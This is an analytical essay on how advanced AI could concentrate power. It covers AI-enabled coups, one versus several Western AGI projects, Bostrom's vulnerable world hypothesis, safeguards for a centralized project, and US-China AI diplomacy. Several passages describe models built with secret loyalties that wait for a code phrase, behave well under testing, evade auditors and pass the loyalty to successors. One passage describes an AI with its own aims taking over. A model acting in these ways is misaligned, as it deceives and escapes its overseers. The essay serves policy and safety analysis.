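A leader with sole control of advanced AI might be able to put down opposition at home without soldiers. Nuclear weapons do not give a leader that power. Their locks stop an officer from using one without the president's permission but do not restrain the president. This matters little at home, because nobody can run a country by threatening to blow up its cities. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that the Soviet hardliners who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 had all three of the country's nuclear briefcases at one point. Their coup still collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds outside the Russian parliament.

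### How a leader could do without other people

Anthropic fears that AI could replace the people who might refuse a dictator's orders, and this concern applies to elected leaders too. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need soldiers to hold the streets, police to arrest opponents, officials to falsify records and workers to keep the economy going. A plot with thousands of participants is also hard to keep secret. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, legislators voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed him from office, attributed this partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

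AI could weaken this check without anyone planning it. Armies and ministries would adopt AI systems because they were cheaper and faster than people, and would gradually lay off staff. Eventually the government could operate without those people, and whoever set the systems' instructions would decide whose orders they followed. A general's resignation in protest would not deprive the government of any troops. Strikes would lose their effect if machines did most of the work, and a government that drew its revenue from automated companies would depend less on ordinary taxpayers.

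Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. The simplest way is to build AI that openly obeys the head of an institution. A military robot that followed every order from its chain of command would look well disciplined, but it would also follow an order to surround Congress.

The group could also hide the loyalty. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model is secretly loyal if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without disclosing this. A simple version might wait for a code phrase and then switch off a base's air defences. A sophisticated one would constantly look for opportunities to help its master and use its own judgement about how to do so. Testers would be unlikely to stumble on the code phrase,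 and a sophisticated model might behave well whenever it suspected a test. A secretly loyal model that helped to train its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train secret loyalties into open models, and that auditors who see only the models' answers can miss them. It also mentions a commercial model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior may not have been deliberate, and outsiders noticed it. A loyalty that went undetected for years and then helped carry out a coup would be much harder to build.

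Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the best models. They could use these models to plan a coup, find flaws in military software or design weapons, while anyone who might oppose them had only older ones. Companies normally have a commercial reason to sell their best models, although Anthropic has already withheld Mythos from the public for safety reasons.

A coup by a robot army is a long way off. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, and replacing them with robots would take years and a lot of money from Congress. Office work is easier to automate. A president could use AI to replace prosecutors and tax inspectors who might refuse to harass opponents or might tell a newspaper about it, and for a long time this might look like ordinary cost-cutting.

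### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, examines whether a single project would make such abuses more likely. Hadshar and Davidson define centralizing as merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leading one, so that only one organisation trains the underlying models.

A single project would not have to race other American developers. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to help less than it seems, because teams inside the project would still compete and regulators could slow several companies down without merging them. Like Amodei, they also think competition can encourage safety, for example by giving companies a reason to scrutinise each other's models.

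Hadshar and Davidson think the effect of centralizing on the race with China could go either way. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get far enough ahead to pause. But Beijing might pool its own chips in response, or try to hold America back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause. They concede that centralizing could lengthen the American lead if China lacked the chips to respond. Huawei's lag behind Nvidia makes this fairly plausible, although Chinese models have stayed only months behind.

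A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help with security. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack sooner, before its defences were ready. Having more employees could also make it harder to secure. In the online discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the authors' side gives the example of the government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with a crash project that employs 1,000.

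A commenter there answers that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If they have to divide their efforts among three companies, their chance of success at each might fall to 33%. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one company loses its model is still about 70%, and each company would have to reduce its risk to about 21% to match the single project. One author replies that the comparison matters less than whether security is good enough, and expects that the government could protect two to five companies to a very high standard.

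Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company has now, and no competitor would force it to sell its best models. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one organisation than to six. On the other side, they acknowledge that a chief executive could use fierce competition as an excuse to skip the checks that would expose a secret loyalty.

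This is why they lean against centralizing. They have seen no design that would reliably restrain the project, and they ask what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. They also doubt that a merger is inevitable. For example, if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue equally and each cover its training costs.

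But they call the overall effect "very unclear" and list several ways they could be wrong. Regulation might fail to slow competing companies, or only a single project might be secure enough. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, lower than many other researchers do, and have not modelled how to weigh that danger against dictatorship. They think how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen. In a later comment, Davidson wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

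### More projects, more chances to lose control

A human dictatorship is a danger only if people keep control of the AI. One commenter, who worries more about losing control, compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are deadly. If each project independently had a 5% chance of disaster, the total risk would be 14% with three projects and 26% with six. The commenter thinks attack is easier than defence, so a safe AI would give little protection against a dangerous one that another company built three months later.

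The draws aren't really independent, because the leading companies train their models in similar ways. If a shared method is unsound, it may fail for everyone, so another company using it adds less risk than calculated, though a company much more careless than the others adds more.

Davidson replies that one good company might make the others safer. It could discover a reliable way to control AI, or produce evidence that ordinary training makes models dangerous, and its competitors and regulators would then have to respond. If the government picked one of the top five companies at random and closed the others, it might close that one. The commenter doubts that companies would give such valuable secrets away. Davidson accepts that his argument could fail once AI can design weapons that could end the world, but in late 2024, when he wrote this, he expected the argument to hold for the next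 few years.

Some commenters expect a single project to be slow, which would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. One of them cites nuclear fusion, where many groups tried different designs in the 1960s until supporters of one very large type of reactor won most of the government money. Progress then became very slow, though another commenter thinks fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics anyway. Others don't want this kind of delay, because a slow bureaucracy could also make the project worse at safety.

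People who fear losing control of AI also have a reason to worry about coups. A leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal, and could not easily ask people to supervise it, since they might object to the coup. As a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out, this would make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take over instead.

### When only central control might prevent disaster

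Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Cities would not last long, and a government that wanted to save them would have to watch everybody. He writes that we were lucky that bombs need uranium or plutonium, and that we may not be as lucky with a later invention.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic" condition. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He calls the world semi-anarchic because states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People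 also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they had to sacrifice a great deal to do it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

Suppose a future AI model could teach anyone to make a plague. Vaccines might stop that plague, but defenders would also need an answer to every other weapon the model could design. Threats of retaliation that may deter nine nuclear states won't deter thousands of individuals, some of whom want to die. Governments would struggle to restrict ordinary laboratory supplies the way they restrict uranium, or to recall a model's weights once they were published. Someone would then have to keep the most capable models away from most people and be strong enough to stop anyone else from building them.

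Bostrom describes an extreme form of protection in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of an attack. He estimates it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. For the purposes of his hypothesis, he adds, one dominant superpower would be enough if it could impose protection on everyone else in an emergency. Some advocates of American control want something close to such a superpower.

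However, he doesn't recommend either. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he deliberately leaves most objections to surveillance and world government out of his analysis. He also warns that a surveillance system built only for emergencies would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government would be a single point of failure.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological progress may not have to continue. The first objection does little to answer Bostrom if one person could cause the catastrophe. A better reply is that his argument supports strict rules more than it supports a single owner. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs their own DNA synthesis machine. A few AI companies could sell their services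 under similar supervision.

Having several companies doesn't disperse power if one government commands them all. A president who could decide what each company built, and for whom, would in effect control a single project. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June showed how quickly officials can override a company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the only agencies able to check models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch. That branch has great influence over the companies and could have a motive to plant such loyalties. Companies can act as a check on the president only if they can refuse him, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and survive.

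### The One Ring

Some opponents of a single project compare it to the One Ring in J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which could give its bearer enough power to rule the world. Several of Tolkien's wisest characters refuse the Ring because they fear what they would become.

People who make this comparison think the project would be wrong in one respect even if its leaders meant well. Everyone else would suddenly lose power without having had any say, and would then live at the leaders' discretion, which Pettit calls domination. By contrast, someone who gains influence by persuading people or selling them things leaves them free to say no.

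The comparison also includes an account of how power corrupts. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are. Colleagues object to bad behaviour, and customers go elsewhere. A leader with an obedient AI workforce would feel much less of this pressure, and the position would attract people who wanted to escape it. Having two or three projects instead of one would restore some of the pressure, unless their leaders colluded.

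But Tolkien's Ring turns every good intention to evil, while AI can do much good. His heroes also destroy the Ring, so the story supports halting AI development at least as well as it supports competition among companies. And in Bostrom's world, it would be dangerous to refuse the power to stop a plague. Both arguments are compatible with a controller that can stop dangerous AI but can't freely use AI for its own ends.

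### Safeguards for a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a government project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Her main concern is that the project might lose control of its AI or let someone steal or misuse it, and she leaves concentration of power for others to study. The table combines her ideas with safeguards against a leader who abuses the project.

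| Safeguard | What it would stop | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can halt training | A dangerous run that managers want to finish | The project's leaders, unless Congress made it law |
| An independent board must approve each stage | A leader who pushes ahead alone | Congress, by changing the law; the president, by replacing members |
| Congress, inspectors and courts oversee the project | Secret use of AI against citizens | The president, by dismissing inspectors; Congress, by weakening the law |
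| Models refuse unlawful orders, and outsiders audit them | Abuses that soldiers or officials might once have refused to commit | Anyone who can retrain the models |
| The project trains models, and other companies sell them | Exclusive access and monopoly prices | The project's leaders or the government, by withholding new models |

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer halt would need approval from more senior people. The official who carried out halts would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it could talk them out of a halt. The president could also order a halt, but restarting would require the board's agreement.

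The board would consist of technical experts, and its most important decisions would need a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse bases it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding. But the AI board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, so it could not stop a president from using a reliable model against political opponents. Congress would have to forbid such uses separately. Presidents can also put pressure on boards like this. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body on which she bases her proposal.

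She would also give the project its own inspector general, who could demand documents, hear from whistleblowers and report to Congress. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The dismissals support the Foundation for American Innovation's call for an evaluator outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is an obvious candidate, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that it has the technical expertise. Congress could also require a judge's warrant before the project used AI to investigate Americans. A secret court already approves some surveillance this way, but it usually hears only the government's side, so judges would need their own experts.

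Models that refuse to help with a coup would replace some of the resistance that soldiers and officials provide now. The difficult cases would be orders that the president's lawyers called legal and others did not, so the models would need instructions to follow the courts. Anyone who could retrain the models could remove these instructions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends controls on access to the training process that bind even executives. It also recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get their testing tools from someone other than the model's maker. A model that declines to act is much less dangerous than one that acts against its operators, although people who fear losing control may dislike the idea of AI that disobeys.

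The last safeguard would limit the project to basic training and safety tests. Private companies would adapt its models and sell them, so the public would have access to AI nearly as good as the project's own. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest requiring any dominant developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If Bostrom's fears are justified, the project would have to hold back any model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, which would give it an excuse to hold back others. Unlike competing companies, the project would not lose customers by withholding its models, so it would sell them only because a rule required it. The companies would depend on the project for every new model, and it could cut off any company that had offended the government.

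## Does a national lead help or hinder international agreement?

A country with a lead in AI could use it to get others to accept limits on the technology, and could accept some itself. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage. China would then have more reason to make concessions, and the United States could slow down for a few months without falling behind.

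Others expect the pursuit of a lead to ruin the talks. Chinese officials who keep hearing that America must stay ahead may decide that American safety proposals are another way to hold China back. American officials can find a reason to refuse limits whatever the size of their lead. They can say that slowing down is too risky if China is close behind, or that America doesn't need China's agreement if it is far behind.

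Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year, which gives some evidence about whether a national lead helps or hinders agreement. If a lead helps, we would expect China to have offered more as America's advantage became clearer, and Washington to have been willing to give up some speed in return. If seeking a lead hinders agreement, we would expect China to have avoided safety talks and Washington to have refused limits.

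### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April. The company quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to an army still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. At their summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety.

The timing fits the idea that a visible lead makes a rival more willing to negotiate. But the United States and China had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and Washington had its own reasons to want more talks. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials think such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

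Washington made the next proposal on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the governments agreed to open a channel for these warnings and to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence.

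Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). About a week later, when he announced the White House Accord with American companies, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

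On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump then told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that America would not allow rules that stifled it, as reported in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

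His private meeting with Xi that day was more cooperative. According to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Trump asked for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, and Xi asked for more coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

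### A hotline and a rule about weapons

Neither agreement slows AI development, but the hotline could still prevent a war. If a model escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked American power stations, the United States might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government. An early warning from Beijing could stop the United States from retaliating.

The hotline's details are unsettled. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to use it, because admitting that a model had escaped would reveal to a rival what the model could do and how badly its makers had guarded it. The hotline also depends on the other side answering, and China's defence minister declined a call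 from his American counterpart in February 2023 after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The rule about weapons is vaguer still. Bessent said that it covers "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that it forbids AI to act alone in "major military actions". A drone could not choose its own targets under the first description, but it could under the second if a person had ordered the operation. Xiong's account mentions no military agreement, only Xi's general remark about human control. The principle isn't new, since Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain how either country could check that the other was following the rule.

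### Who has refused limits

China took part in safety talks this year even as Washington tightened its chip controls. Xi publicly asked for more coordination than Trump did. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, correctly predicted that the scandal would not end the talks. After the May summit, academics at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

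The fear that a leading country would refuse limits has more support. Trump gave American leadership as his reason for avoiding guardrails, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Anthropic could reply that the lead is only a few months, and that Washington would be more relaxed with a lead of one or two years. But a president who refuses limits to preserve American leadership could give the same reason however large the lead became.

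Xi's requests are weaker evidence of good faith than they seem. A country that is behind benefits from limits on the country ahead, so Americans have as much reason to suspect Chinese talk of safety as the Chinese have to suspect American talk of it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but consider mistrust a serious obstacle. Xi also gives up nothing by asking for coordination when nobody has proposed a specific limit. An offer to let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre would have been much better evidence, but neither side made such an offer at the summits.

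This year's diplomacy also didn't test whether a lead gives Washington leverage. The September talks did not cover the chips that many Chinese companies want, so Washington did not offer access to those chips in exchange for limits on AI.

The Cold War record is longer but mixed. The Baruch Plan failed when America had a monopoly on the bomb. In 1963, when America had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The two superpowers did not limit long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviets had caught up. The test ban also had two advantages that had little to do with the size of the American lead, since people in both countries feared radioactive fallout and each government could detect the other's tests from abroad.

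### Slowing down while keeping the chips

Some of the pressure for an international agreement comes from AI companies' own staff. More than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools have to come before an agreement, because a government can't credibly promise to slow down if nobody knows how to do it or how to check whether a rival has slowed down too.

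The signers work for companies that are ahead, but evidently don't think that is enough. Many AI employees also own shares in their employers, so slower progress could cost them money. But the letter didn't commit them or their employers to anything. In September the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the two governments to agree on which safety concerns were most urgent and to share research. The dialogue that followed may eventually take up these proposals, but the governments have announced nothing that would slow AI down.

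Amodei proposed a fuller plan that month. He wanted labs to take in outside evaluators, companies in democracies to slow down, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". An agreement with China would give democracies more time to slow down than the controls alone could. Amodei welcomed the hotline in November.

One objection is that export controls work against coordination, because Beijing would be slowing down alongside a country that is working to keep it behind. Washington also can't trade the controls for concessions if it refuses to relax them on any terms. MacCarthy calls the controls a policy of the past. He argues that the Chinese government does not want American chips in its AI systems, because Washington could exploit the dependence, and that the controls only help China's push for self-sufficiency. If he is right,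 the controls will gradually stop being useful for either slowing China down or bargaining with it.

Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to develop its own. But Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of getting restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". Chinese companies may want chips that their government would prefer them not to buy. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, so export controls may remain useful for some time.

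Amodei's defenders can also point out that America and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Cold War, and still signed arms treaties with Moscow. The plan should therefore work for measures that don't affect who is ahead, such as hotlines and shared methods of testing models. A joint limit on training would be much harder to agree, because a freeze would keep China in second place. Washington could offer to relax the chip controls in stages as China admitted inspectors. That would give China a reason to agree, but it could accept the chips and later expel the inspectors. Amodei promises not to relax the controls, which avoids this risk but also means Washington can't offer China the deal.

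### China's alternative

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China argued that every country has an equal right to develop AI and that AI should always remain under human control. It opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, an obvious reference to American chip controls, and supported discussing a new international institution within the United Nations. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

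On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. The agreement describes an independent organisation based in Shanghai that will promote international cooperation and work to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. It commits members to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", a phrase China has long used for the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad.

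A headquarters in Shanghai doesn't prove that China will run the organisation for its own benefit, and many countries will accept one member's dominance if they get something useful in return. The International Monetary Fund is in Washington, and the United States has enough votes to block its most important decisions, yet nearly every country belongs to it. China has a similar veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, which Britain and Germany joined despite American objections.

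The new organisation would be a shared scheme if it could make China do something it didn't want to do, such as admit inspectors to a data centre or share the models that Chinese companies have begun to keep private. None of the aims Xinhua lists are like this. For now, the organisation looks more like a rival bid for leadership, though it could still bring its members training and cheap technology. China's contributions will be one measure of how serious it is. At the Asia-Pacific summit, Xi offered $20 million for regional cooperation on digital technology, clean energy and small businesses, which would buy only about 640 H100 chips at 2025 prices even if all of it went on AI chips.

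The United States has little standing to complain, because it rejects global governance of AI and mainly offers to sell other countries American products. A government that wants a say in how the world controls AI may prefer a seat in a Shanghai-based organization to a contract with an American supplier.

### What other countries want and what they can withhold

At Davos in January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies). His complaint applies to dependence on any foreign power, however friendly, for something essential. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, foreign customers lost access to them too and had no say in the decision.

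Chip controls also restrict what other countries may do. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in November the United States moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Data centre owners in those countries may lose customers because of a contest between the United States and China that their own governments did not start.

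Many countries other than the United States and China could benefit from an American lead. Japan and South Korea have more to fear from a stronger China than from a stronger America, and allies may get early access to models that find flaws in their networks. Other countries benefit from the rivalry because they can compare American and Chinese offers and bargain with both. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would make the world safer if it slowed a dangerous race. But if the two powers wrote the rules alone, everyone else would still depend on them and have less room to bargain.

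Chipmaking equipment is the most powerful thing other countries can withhold. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and production would soon suffer without regular servicing from ASML. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of Nvidia's AI chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make most of the fast memory those chips need.

But this equipment is hard to use as a threat. ASML's machines contain American parts, which has helped Washington press the Dutch government to limit sales to China. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection. Withholding new chips would not stop the millions already running in American data centres. America would find it harder to punish several of these countries acting together than one alone, and they would do better to demand a share in decisions than to threaten to cut America off.

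Large markets give other governments some influence too. The European Union's AI Act requires any company that sells the most powerful models there, wherever it is based, to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. A company could leave Europe, but it would lose a market of about 450 million people. However, the rules largely depend on a company selling its model in Europe, so Europe will have little influence over the strongest American models if labs keep them for internal use.

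Talent gives other countries the least leverage. Many researchers in American labs come from India, Europe, Canada and China, but a democratic government can't order its citizens home. It can offer them jobs, though few countries have enough chips to attract those who want to work at the frontier. American immigration policy probably affects where these researchers live more than anything their own governments do.

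### Promises that others could check

Since other countries can't easily force the leader to share power, they may have to rely on its promises. They can trust a promise more if they can tell when the leader breaks it, and if breaking it would hurt the leader. American promises also carry the risk that the next president won't keep them. In 2018 Trump abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. The table compares several promises that a leader in AI might make.

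| Promise | What others could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share the profits | Payments into a fund that other countries control | Income that companies move elsewhere |
| Give others access to the best models | Whether foreign users get the same model as Americans | Better models that nobody has released |
| Admit inspectors | The number of chips at a site, power use and records of training | Secret sites and new methods |
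| Pause large training runs | Sudden changes in a data centre's activity | Training disguised as work for customers |
| Keep humans in charge of weapons | Written rules, and records after an incident | Whether a person really made the decision |
| Never use AI to dominate others | Very little until it happens | The leader's intentions |

A promise to share money is the easiest to verify, and the leading country can't take back what it has already paid. But sharing money doesn't limit the leader's power. Access to models is worth more to many countries, although the leader can switch it off at any time. Those countries would be safer from being cut off if they had their own copies of the weights, but every extra copy gives spies another target.

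Inspection would do the most to show that a leading nation accepted real limits. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah and American inspectors beside one in Votkinsk, Russia. The largest AI data centres are also few and hard to hide, so inspectors could work beside them in much the same way. Their reports would convince more people if the inspectors came from several countries, including some outside the American alliance.

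Limits on military use are the hardest to check. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but many American officials don't rely on this because nothing about the weapons prevents China from breaking its word. A promise to keep humans in charge of AI weapons has the same weakness. A soldier who has three seconds to approve each target has little control over the decision, and an army could remove even that step with a software update. Investigators might be able to examine sealed records after an attack, but only if the attacking army agreed to hand them over.

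Inspections cannot show that a country will behave well once nobody can resist it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Countries that fear American dominance in AI therefore have good reason to demand inspections and a say in decisions now, while American companies still depend on them for machines, customers and researchers.
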